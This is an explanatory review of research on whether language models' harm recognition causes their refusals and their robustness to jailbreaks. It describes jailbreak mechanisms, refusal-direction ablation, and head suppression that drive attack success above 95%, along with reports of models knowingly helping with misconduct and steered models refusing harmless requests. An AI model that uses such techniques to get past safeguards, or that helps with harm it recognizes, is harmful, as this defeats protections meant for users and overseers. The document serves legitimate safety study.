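# Whether Safety Judgments in Language Models Determine Their Robustness to Harmful Requests

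## What is meant by safety judgment, robustness and cause

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse harmful requests. Most can also tell a user whether a request is harmful, but they often fail to refuse requests that they can recognize as harmful. The same model can call a request wrong in one conversation and carry it out in another. Researchers disagree about how much recognizing harm has to do with refusing.

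Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, gave eight models requests for help with fabrication, plagiarism and similar violations. In some conversations they asked only whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct, and in others they simply made the request. When the wording hid the violation most thoroughly, the models identified 91% of the requests as misconduct but refused about a third. They refused 85% of the most openly worded requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled 5.9% of the misconduct requests it had recognized, while GPT-4o fulfilled 72.5%. The high recognition rates somewhat overstate how well the models identify misconduct, because the same models also labelled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct. Even so, failure to recognize misconduct cannot explain most of the compliance.

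Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found that this gap depends heavily on the subject. He tested five models with publicly downloadable weights on scenarios from seven areas, asking each model once to analyze a harm and once to help commit it. The share of cases in which a model identified the harm well and also gave substantive help ran from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for the design of surveillance systems. The analytical version of each scenario stated that there was a harm to find, which makes it an easy test of recognition. Bugaud also tested five closed models through a commercial coding product. They gave harmful help far less often, averaging between 0.2% and 12.6% of the time over the seven areas, though the product's own filters may explain part of that difference.

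### How models learn to refuse, and how attackers get around it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and calculating again. Inside the model, a series of layers turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry the information the model has computed about the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a very large and varied body of text, then refine it through post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements in capability to post-training.

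Safety training belongs to this later stage. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how developers typically adjust the model using human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. People or models compare possible answers, and the training makes the preferred answers more probable. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal. In its basic form, this training rewards the answer and does not separately reward a correct judgment of the request. A model could therefore learn to refuse by assessing each request or by picking up on wording that tends to go with refusals. Recognition does seem to improve during training. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to tell safe from unsafe text as a by-product of training models to refuse.

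A jailbreak is an input that someone has crafted to make a safety-trained model give help it would normally refuse. The attacker may need nothing more than an ordinary chat window. Robustness, in turn, means how reliably a model withholds harmful help, whether the request is plain or crafted. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives harmful help under a given attack. For *n* harmful requests *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, it is

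attack success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(*τ*(*P*ᵢ)), *P*ᵢ)

Here *τ* is the attack, which turns a plain request into a crafted one, and *L* is the model, which produces a response. *J* is a judge, either a person or another program, that scores the response 1 if it gives the harmful help and 0 otherwise.

Every term in this formula is a choice, and a different choice can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail for this reason. For example, a rate that counts the best of many attempts at each request measures something different from a rate based on single attempts. They liken such comparisons to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another.

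A model can also have a low rate of harmful responses because it misunderstands the requests. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for such responses, which included instructions for a bath bomb in reply to a question about an actual bomb. A model that cannot follow a disguised request gives no harmful help, even though it has not recognized the harm. Misunderstanding is therefore a possible explanation whenever a model with poor judgment resists an attack.

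### Prompted, internal and written judgments

A safety judgment is a model's assessment of whether a request, an answer or an action is harmful. Researchers measure it in three ways, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as one. The harmless question "how to kill the lights in my room?", an example from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), can illustrate all three.

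The prompted judgment is the verdict a model gives when asked directly whether a request could cause harm. For example, a researcher shows the model the question about the lights and asks if it could cause harm, and the model answers no. Hoang and colleagues measure this judgment by the share of correct verdicts on 596 harmful and benign queries.

The internal judgment is information about harmfulness that researchers can read from the model's activations without asking the model whether a request is harmful. They give the model the question about killing the lights as an ordinary request, then check whether its activations at the end of the question are closer to those that harmless requests usually produce or to those that harmful requests produce. The activations should be closer to those for harmless requests, despite the word "kill".

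The written judgment is a verdict that the model writes in its reasoning before it answers or acts. Given the question about the lights, the model might first note that the user wants to switch off a lamp and that nothing here is dangerous, then explain where to look for the switch.

A result about one of these need not hold for the others. A prompted verdict usually comes from a separate conversation, and Meguimtsop and Acuna warn that it does not establish what the model encodes while it is fulfilling the request. Training might teach a model to give wrong verdicts when asked without changing its activations much. The activations may also hold information about harm that the model never uses in its answer. A written verdict differs from both because it becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate its next tokens, so it can affect the answer in a way that an unstated verdict cannot.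 Meguimtsop and Acuna saw more refusals when instructions made the models state a verdict first.

Refusal should be defined separately from safety judgment, robustness and cause. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes harmfulness recognition, the ability to assess whether an instruction is harmful, from refusal execution, the decision to withhold a response once the model has recognized the harm. The distinction is useful, but the definition of refusal execution assumes that recognition comes first, which is the point in dispute. It is safer to define refusal by the response alone, as declining to help for any reason.

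### Cause as the result of an intervention

Safety judgments and refusals are correlated to some extent in almost any safety-trained model, but this alone doesn't establish that the judgments cause the refusals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, a correlation between two events seems to indicate that one of them causes the other or that they share a cause. Here, judging a request harmful may cause the model to refuse it. A model that has already refused may call the request harmful because that fits what it has just written. Or something in the request, such as an alarming word, may cause both the judgment and the refusal.

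An account of cause that many statisticians and experimental scientists share separates these cases by asking what would happen under an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm. Moving the needle by hand, however, does nothing to the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that someone has set rather than observed. In that notation, with "low" for a low reading,

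P(storm | low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(low)) = P(storm).

Applied to language models, the definition says that the judgment causes refusal if changing the judgment alone changes refusal. Most of the difficulty is in changing only the judgment. The encyclopedia entry lists four conditions for a proper intervention. The intervention must completely determine the judgment, it must not affect refusal by any other route, whatever causes the intervention must not affect refusal by another route, and the other causes of refusal must keep their values.

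These conditions usually fail through something like a placebo effect. Patients who receive a drug may recover because being treated encourages them, even if the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, extra training that improves a model's verdicts might also make the model more cautious in general. The model would then refuse more often, whether or not the better verdicts were a cause.

The size of the effect is the difference that the change makes:

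P(refusal | do(judgment = harmful)) − P(refusal | do(judgment = harmless))

If the difference is not zero, the judgment influences refusal. The claim that it determines refusal is much stronger. It means that once the judgment is set, the refusal follows whatever else the request contains. Suppose that switching the verdict from harmless to harmful raised refusals from 10% to 40%. The judgment would have a large influence, yet the model would still help with 60% of the requests it had judged harmful. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models fulfilled 66% of the most covert requests that the models had called misconduct. This shows that the prompted judgment does not determine refusal. It leaves open whether the judgment influences refusal, because in this comparison the researchers observed the verdicts and did not set them.

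The effect can also vary with circumstances. A judgment might determine the model's response to a plain request but have very little effect once an attacker has reworded it. The effect could also reduce robustness, since a more accurate judgment could in principle make some attack more likely to succeed.

Safety judgment and refusal could be causally related in two simple ways. In a chain, the request produces a judgment, and the judgment determines whether the model refuses. Anything that weakens the judgment should then weaken refusal. With a shared cause, the request produces internal information that two separate processes use, one to form the judgment and the other to produce the refusal. Judgment and refusal would normally agree, but changing the judgment alone would not affect refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a current version of the shared-cause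 account, in which refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment draws on a much broader range of the same content. Mixtures are also possible, since judgment could influence refusal even if the two share a cause.

### The explanation of 2023 and the views that followed

Wei and colleagues gave what became the standard account of why jailbreaks work, although they did not measure judgment. They proposed that safety training can fail in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where an attacker writes a request so that refusing it conflicts with the model's other training objectives, such as continuing text plausibly and following instructions. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand and fulfill a harmful request written in an unusual form that it never learned to refuse.

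Wei and colleagues built attacks based on these two principles and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' safety testing. The researchers concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the models' capabilities.

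Both explanations are consistent with a model either recognizing or failing to recognize that a request is harmful. Under competing objectives, the model might recognize the harm but help anyway because other aims outweigh it, or the attack might disrupt its judgment. Under mismatched generalization, the request's unusual form might keep the model from recognizing the harm, or the model might recognize it but not have learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues scored responses, which look the same in all of these cases.

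Their two categories are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. Defenses have become harder to break. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months, although every system tested was eventually jailbroken. General capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so it is a poor predictor of robustness, and any effect of safety judgment has to be measured separately.

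Researchers now hold three competing views of that effect. Chu, Sun and Weng argue in *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) that recognizing harm drives refusal, so strengthening the parts of a model that detect harm makes it more robust. Zhao and colleagues argue that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack can suppress refusal while leaving the internal judgment largely intact. Hoang and colleagues argue that better judgment creates a weakness, because an attacker can use a model's ability to recognize harm to attack it.

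These positions are less directly opposed than they seem, because Chu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues study what happens inside the network, whereas Hoang and colleagues measure and train the verdicts that models give when asked. Better detection of harm could make a model refuse more harmful requests that are stated plainly and still leave it more exposed to an attack that exploits its judgment.

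## How to test whether a judgment causes a behavior

The three views predict different results when someone changes a model's safety judgment and nothing else. No existing method changes only the judgment. Researchers can compare verdicts with refusals, look for the judgment in the activations, alter the activations, copy them from one run to another, or retrain the model. Methods later in this list generally support stronger causal claims, but none rules out every other explanation.

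### Correlation across requests and models

The cheapest test is to record a model's verdict and its response on many requests, then compare how often it refuses the requests it flags as harmful with how often it refuses the rest:

gap = P(refusal | flagged) − P(refusal | not flagged)

A model may refuse the requests it flags as harmful far more often than those it doesn't, which can misleadingly suggest that the judgment controls refusal almost completely. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 100 harmful requests. The model flags 90 and refuses 84 of those (93%). It refuses only 1 of the 10 it does not flag (10%), a gap of about 83 points.

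Now suppose the researcher can switch the flag without changing anything else. The model refuses 86 of the 100 requests when she forces the flag on and 80 when she forces it off, so the flag's causal effect is 6 percentage points.

A shared cause can produce both results. Perhaps most of the requests are blunt, and blunt wording leads the model to flag a request and also, through a separate process, to refuse it. The model would then refuse nearly all of the blunt requests even without the flag. If the flag never makes a refusal less likely, the invented requests must divide like this:

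| What the model does | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with the flag on or off | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| Refuses only with the flag on | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Helps with the flag on or off | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The flag changes the outcome for 5 of the 90 flagged requests (5.6%). With every flag off, the model would still refuse 79 of those 90 (88%) and 1 of the other 10 (10%). The flag does not cause this 78-point difference, which accounts for almost all of the original gap in refusal rates between the two groups.

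Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because models that judge better usually differ in size and training too. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of one model from successive stages of its training. A simple attack succeeded on 100% of requests against the untuned version, 50% after the first stage of post-training, 67% after the second and 90% after the last. Any measure of judgment that also changed from stage to stage would correlate with robustness in some way, even if it didn't affect robustness.

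### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They record the activations *h* at one layer and one token for many requests, label each request as harmful or harmless, and fit the weights *w* and *b* in

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Researchers then test the probe on new requests. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That information may be harmfulness itself or something that accompanies it in the data, such as alarming words. Even if it is harmfulness, the later layers may not use it.

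*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested whether a language model uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, by erasing it from the model's activations and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. High probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property. The equivalent test for safety judgments would be to erase the information about harm and check whether the model refuses less often.

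In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version of this test to a probe for truth. They broke the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into thousands of simpler components, called features. They ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answers responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements held back from the ranking, the order was the same but the difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%).

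Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, measure a neuron's causal effect by setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the model's output becomes more or less safe. Doing this for every neuron takes too much computation, so they also treat the weights of a probe as a sign of each neuron's causal influence. Tiwari and colleagues studied truth rather than harm, but their findings are a good reason to distrust using probe weights this way.

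### Steering, ablation and the refusal direction

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. A direction is a vector along which something such as harmfulness or refusal varies. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one average from another:

*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

They can then steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations *x* or subtracting it while the model runs. They can also ablate the direction, which removes whatever part of *x* lies along it:

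steering: *x*′ = *x* + *αr*

ablation: *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *α* sets the strength and *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depends on it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the template for this kind of experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at several tokens just after the request. They then used separate validation data to choose the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but when the direction was ablated, they refused far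 fewer and gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction reduced refusals and adding it increased them in every family of models tested, which is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal. But the direction did not determine the outcome in all conditions. On a standard set of harmful requests, permanently removing it from Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the model's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 22.6% with it.

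It is less clear what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless requests differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse, so the subtraction mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues also chose their direction for its effect on refusal. The model could have given the yoga answer because it misjudged yoga as harmful, or because it had begun a refusal and then completed it with a typical reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues later reported a separate direction for harmfulness, so a test of judgment needs more than the refusal direction.

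Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) revised the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They found several that controlled refusal independently, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction controlled refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so geometry alone can't establish that two mechanisms are separate.

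Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests and of questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, but steering along almost any of them had much the same effect. With steering, Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Steering this strong makes a model refuse indiscriminately, so a higher refusal rate after steering is not evidence of better judgment. Joad and colleagues say their interventions test whether the directions are relevant and do not establish causal mediation.

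The latest results partly restore the original finding. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions they needed to control refusal reliably in two small models. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions each worked about equally well. Five were not enough for refusals in general, including those that follow an instruction to decline everything.

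### Activation patching and causal mediation

Steering adds an artificial vector, which may put the model in a state that no real request would produce. Activation patching instead uses activations from real requests. Researchers run the model on a harmful request and on a harmless one that is otherwise as similar as possible. They then repeat the harmless run, but replace the activations at one location with those from the harmful run. If the model now tends to refuse, the patched-in activations contribute to refusal.

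The result is usually a fraction of the gap between the two original runs:

fraction closed = (*m*(patched) − *m*(harmless)) / (*m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless))

The measure *m* is often the log-odds of refusal, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that the answer starts with a word typical of refusals, such as "I" in "I cannot". *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses this measure to choose steering vectors. A normalized effect of 0 means the patch did not change *m*, and 1 means it reproduced the full difference.

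The measured effect of a patch depends on the scale. In another invented case, the log-odds of refusal are 3 on the harmful request and −5 on the harmless one, and the patch raises the latter to −1, closing half the gap. In probabilities, refusal is 95% on the harmful request, and the patch raises it from 0.7% to 27% on the harmless one, closing only 28% of the gap.

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. Let *R*(*a*, *b*) be the probability of refusal when the model processes request *a* but has the internal judgment it would form about request *b*. Then

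total effect = *R*(harmful, harmful) − *R*(harmless, harmless)

indirect effect = *R*(harmless, harmful) − *R*(harmless, harmless)

The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that the judgment can produce by itself. If it is close to the total effect, the judgment leads to the refusal. If it is close to zero while the total effect is large, the judgment and the refusal more likely share a cause.

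This reasoning holds only if the patch transfers the judgment and nothing else. A patch at one location copies everything stored there, including the topic, the wording and any decision already made to refuse. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two requests closely or patching only the part of the activations that lies along a harmfulness direction. Patches and ablations can also understate an effect. Joad and colleagues cite work on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses the features that normally produce refusal. A model with such backups might still refuse after a researcher removes its usual refusal mechanism.

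### Retraining the judgment

A researcher can also train a model to give better or worse verdicts, for example with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and then measure its robustness. This doesn't require knowing where the model stores its judgment. Developers train models in similar ways, so the results also show whether training the judgment would make a model safer in practice.

The drawback is that training changes far more than the judgment. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) fine-tuned three models on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the average success rate of one well-known jailbreak rose from 41% to 74%. If they had trained the models to misjudge harm instead, the same rise would have looked like an effect of judgment.

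A retraining experiment therefore needs a second copy of the model that receives the same amount of training in the same format, ideally on the same questions but with the model's original verdicts as the answers. The estimate is then

effect = change after judgment training − change after control training

It also helps to train one copy of the model to give better verdicts and another to give worse ones. General side effects of training should shift both copies' behavior in the same direction, so shifts in opposite directions would suggest that judgment affects behavior. The researcher should then probe the activations to check that the internal judgment changed along with the verdicts.

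### Controls for a sound test

Five checks apply to most of these experiments:

- Random interventions of equal size. Any sufficiently large disturbance can alter a model's answers. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, random planes had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models, so the effect of the chosen plane was not simply a matter of force.
- A dose-response curve. Wollschläger and colleagues require the probability of refusal to rise steadily with the strength of steering. A curve also helps to interpret a null result. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a classifier recovered the truth perfectly from the activations, but steering with small doses produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The model had given none before steering either, so the test could detect only an increase.
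- Held-out cases. Researchers who choose the best of many directions will find one that works on their own examples partly by luck. They need to test it on requests that played no part in the choice.
- A check that nothing else moved. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter model toward "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful responses from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) offers an explanation for such accidents: steering for a harmless purpose can shift the activations for harmful requests toward those typical of harmless ones. Erasing a concept can do damage too. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.
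- Repeated runs. Sampling and training both involve chance. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack with ten random seeds and reported confidence intervals, which makes it possible to tell a small effect from noise.

### Errors in measuring the outcome

An intervention is of little use if the researcher measures the wrong outcome. Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues scored harmful content separately, because a response can contain none of these phrases and still be useless to an attacker. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 62% of 100 responses, compared with 92% for GPT-4 as a judge. Phrase matching wrongly counted more than half of the safe responses as successful attacks.

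A correct count of refusals still isn't a measure of robustness. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave four models 100 plainly worded harmful requests and always took the most probable next token. No model gave a harmful answer. The researchers then built a tree of other likely continuations *y* for each request *x* and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones:

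harmful reachability = Σ P(*y* | *x*), over all harmful *y* in the tree

The average was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The trees covered only the first few tokens of an answer, but across combinations of requests and attacks, the measure's rank correlation with the share of harmful answers in 100 independent samples was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. An experiment that records only the most probable answer could therefore miss a real effect, because weakening a model's judgment might make harmful answers a hundred times more likely and still leave refusal as the most probable response.

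The choice of attack can even reverse the result, so researchers who claim that a change in judgment raises or lowers robustness have to name the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. An attack that rewrites the request after each failure succeeded less often on the safety-trained version (75% against 98%), but an attack that optimizes a string of added characters succeeded more often (67% against 36%).

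Most researchers use an automated judge to score responses, and the results vary widely between judges. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses. One labeled 0.3% of them unsafe and the other 4.4%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. He reports precision, the share of responses labeled harmful that really are, and recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. Three general-purpose chat models had similar or higher precision, between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. These errors carry over directly to the attack success rate:

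measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful. The classifier would label 53% of them harmful, and the three chat models would label 36%, 8% and 3%. The chat models were small and were given one short instruction, so stronger judges may do better.

For a causal test, what matters is how these errors affect a difference between two conditions. If the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in both, it shrinks the effect:

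measured effect = (recall − false alarm rate) × true effect

By this formula, a true change of 20 points in harmful help would appear as about 16 points with Gao's classifier and about 3 with the chat model whose recall was 0.17. A researcher using that chat model might conclude that judgment has almost no influence.

An intervention that changes the judge's error rates can make behavior appear to change when it hasn't. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of responses that the judges had correctly labeled harmful and left the rest unchanged. The chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed fewer than 1%. If training a model's judgment also taught it to apologize before helping, the verdicts of a chat model used as a judge could show a large gain in robustness even though the trained model gave as much harmful help as before.

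Adding more judges does not reliably solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) reports that four specialized judges did little better than chance on average when compared with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful. But accuracy also varied with the attack and the model under attack, and on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. It is safer to have people label a random sample of responses from both conditions, without knowing which condition each response came from, so that the researcher can estimate the judge's errors in each condition.

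## The view that recognizing harm drives refusal

On this view, some parts of a model detect harm and signal other parts, which then produce a refusal. Chu and colleagues make the most detailed case for it. They identified such parts in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, altered them and measured the effects.

### The proposed pathway from detection to refusal

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to a later one, and its attention to a token measures how much it draws on that token. A neuron works on one token at a time, so it cannot compare words. Heads and neurons both add vectors to a running total that every later layer can read, so researchers can remove or double what one head or neuron adds without changing the weights of the others.

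Chu and colleagues used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word. For example, one prompt asks how to make a bomb and its partner asks how to make a model. For each head, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to the changed word:

detection score = average over pairs of (attention to the harmful word − attention to the neutral word)

They call the heads with the highest scores detection heads. Most of these lie in the early and middle layers.

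To find the parts that produce refusals, the researchers had each model answer both prompts. The model typically refused the harmful one and helped with the other. For each layer, the researchers used the difference in average activations between refusals and helpful answers as the refusal direction. Refusal heads and safety neurons are the attention heads and neurons that add most along this direction while the model refuses.

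The researchers then zeroed out the detection heads, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had removed 5% of all heads. The refusal heads' activity along the refusal direction dropped sharply. It dropped even more when they removed up to 3% of neurons, starting with the top safety neurons. Removing equal numbers of random heads or neurons made little difference.

Chu and colleagues also used activation patching on pairs of harmful and neutral prompts. They copied only the detection heads' output from one prompt to the other and measured how much this closed the gap in refusal-head activity. In five of the six models, giving the harmful prompt the neutral prompt's output closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap, and the reverse closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In LLaMA3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The researchers suggest that its pathway may be more diffuse or may partly bypass these heads.

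This is better evidence than a correlation because everything upstream of the patched heads stayed the same, so a shared cause cannot explain why the refusal heads responded. But at least about two-thirds of the gap remained when the harmful prompt ran with the patched heads' neutral output, so much of the refusal signal must reach the refusal heads by other routes. The experiment also measured only activity inside the model, not whether the model refused.

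Two other studies help fill that gap. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) broke the activations of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3.1 model into features. They treated features that mattered for every category of harmful request as refusal features, and those that mattered only for some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability of the word "I", which opens a typical refusal, much more than suppressing the random set did. When the researchers held Llama's refusal features at their normal values, suppressing the harm features rarely produced harmful answers, as expected if the harm features act through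 the refusal features. But the researchers drew both the harm and refusal features from those close to the refusal direction, so the harm features may not represent everything the model encodes about harm.

The other study measured harmful answers directly. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked in two Llama models for attention heads that are active on plain harmful requests and that successful jailbreaks suppress. Most of the heads they found were in early layers. Suppressing eight of them raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95% on requests the model normally refuses. They chose the heads for their contribution to the refusal direction, so these may be early steps in producing a refusal rather than detectors of harm.

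### What happens when detection is stronger

If detection drives refusal, amplifying it should help a model withstand attacks. An early experiment on Llama 2, *Refusal mechanisms initial experiments with Llama 2 7b chat*, found six heads that contributed strongly to refusal, and doubling their patched output made the refusal more explicit. Chu and colleagues applied the same idea to detection by doubling the output of the top 3% of detection heads, and ran an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each request. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard, an automated safety classifier, labeled safe. For the last column, the researchers doubled the output of both kinds of heads and multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5.

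| Model | Unedited | Detection heads doubled | Refusal heads doubled | All three strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 72 | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| LLaMA2 | 55 | 68 | 75 | 95 |
| Mistral | 40 | 79 | 65 | 87 |
| Guanaco | 6 | 8 | 18 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27 | 52 | 46 | 89 |
| Qwen3 | 53 | 91 | 88 | 100 |
| Average | 42 | 66 | 64 | 86 |

Doubling the detection heads raised the rate in every model, though Guanaco's gain of two points is within the variation between repeated runs. Doubling the refusal heads instead worked almost as well on average. These results show that intervening on detection heads is effective, but not that it is better than intervening on the parts nearer the refusal.

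The gains also don't match the patching results very well. In LLaMA3, the detection heads had almost no effect on the refusal heads in one direction and a weak effect in the other, yet doubling them raised safe answers by 25 points. Guanaco had a measurable pathway but gained almost nothing. If the pathway explained the gain in robustness, we would expect Guanaco to gain more than LLaMA3. The patching used plain prompts and the robustness test used attacks, which may explain some of the mismatch, but LLaMA3's extra safety probably didn't come through this pathway.

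Strengthening all three parts helped most, perhaps because different jailbreaks interfere at different points. In *HARC* (2026), a persona-based attack suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request hid the harm. Another, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both signals. Stronger detection should help most when some of the harmfulness signal remains to be amplified and the later parts still respond to it.

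Those later parts can fail separately. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens just before the answer. Reversing selected changes at those tokens restored refusal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, although a probe could already detect the harmful intent.

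The attack strings used for the table were optimized against the unedited models. A real attacker could optimize against the edited ones, so Chu and colleagues rebuilt the attack for each edited model. On average, safe answers rose from 43.2% in the original models to 69.7% in the edited ones. This gain of 26.5 points is smaller than the table's, but it is the more realistic estimate of robustness. Mistral rose from 36% to 62% and Guanaco from 10% to 18%. But every edited model had stronger refusal heads as well as stronger detection heads, and some also had stronger safety neurons, so it is unknown how well stronger detection alone would hold up against a rebuilt attack.

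Human labels support the overall improvement. One annotator, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated 100 responses and judged 68% of the original models' answers safe, compared with 94% for the edited models. The annotator was told to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the gain could come from damage to the models. That damage was usually modest, with accuracy on four standard benchmarks falling by about two points on average.

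### Whether the heads detect harm

Whether these results support a claim about safety judgment depends on what the detection heads detect. Chu and colleagues define these heads by their attention to a changed word, which is much narrower than assessing whether a request is harmful. A head that carries the word "bomb" forward also carries the topic of the request, so patching its output changes more than the information about harm. Later layers might assess the harm instead.

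Results from one-word pairs may also not hold for other prompts. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an undated research application, Tan selected eight heads using a similar attention test. Replacing the heads' output on harmful prompts with their output on the paired harmless prompts removed 90% of the difference in a refusal score. On more varied prompts, the same heads did not seem to affect the refusal rate. Tan's experiment was small, and Chu and colleagues' heads did improve safety on requests outside the original pairs. Still, Tan's result shows that a head can look essential to refusal because of how researchers built the prompts.

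A further check by Chu and colleagues partly answers this objection. In three models, the detection heads contributed about three to four times as much to the refusal direction on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They contributed even less on difficult mathematics problems, so they are evidently not responding to just any unusual or difficult input. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming words independently and found that refusal mainly followed harm, with a smaller effect from the words. However, Kwon tested refusal as a whole, not these heads.

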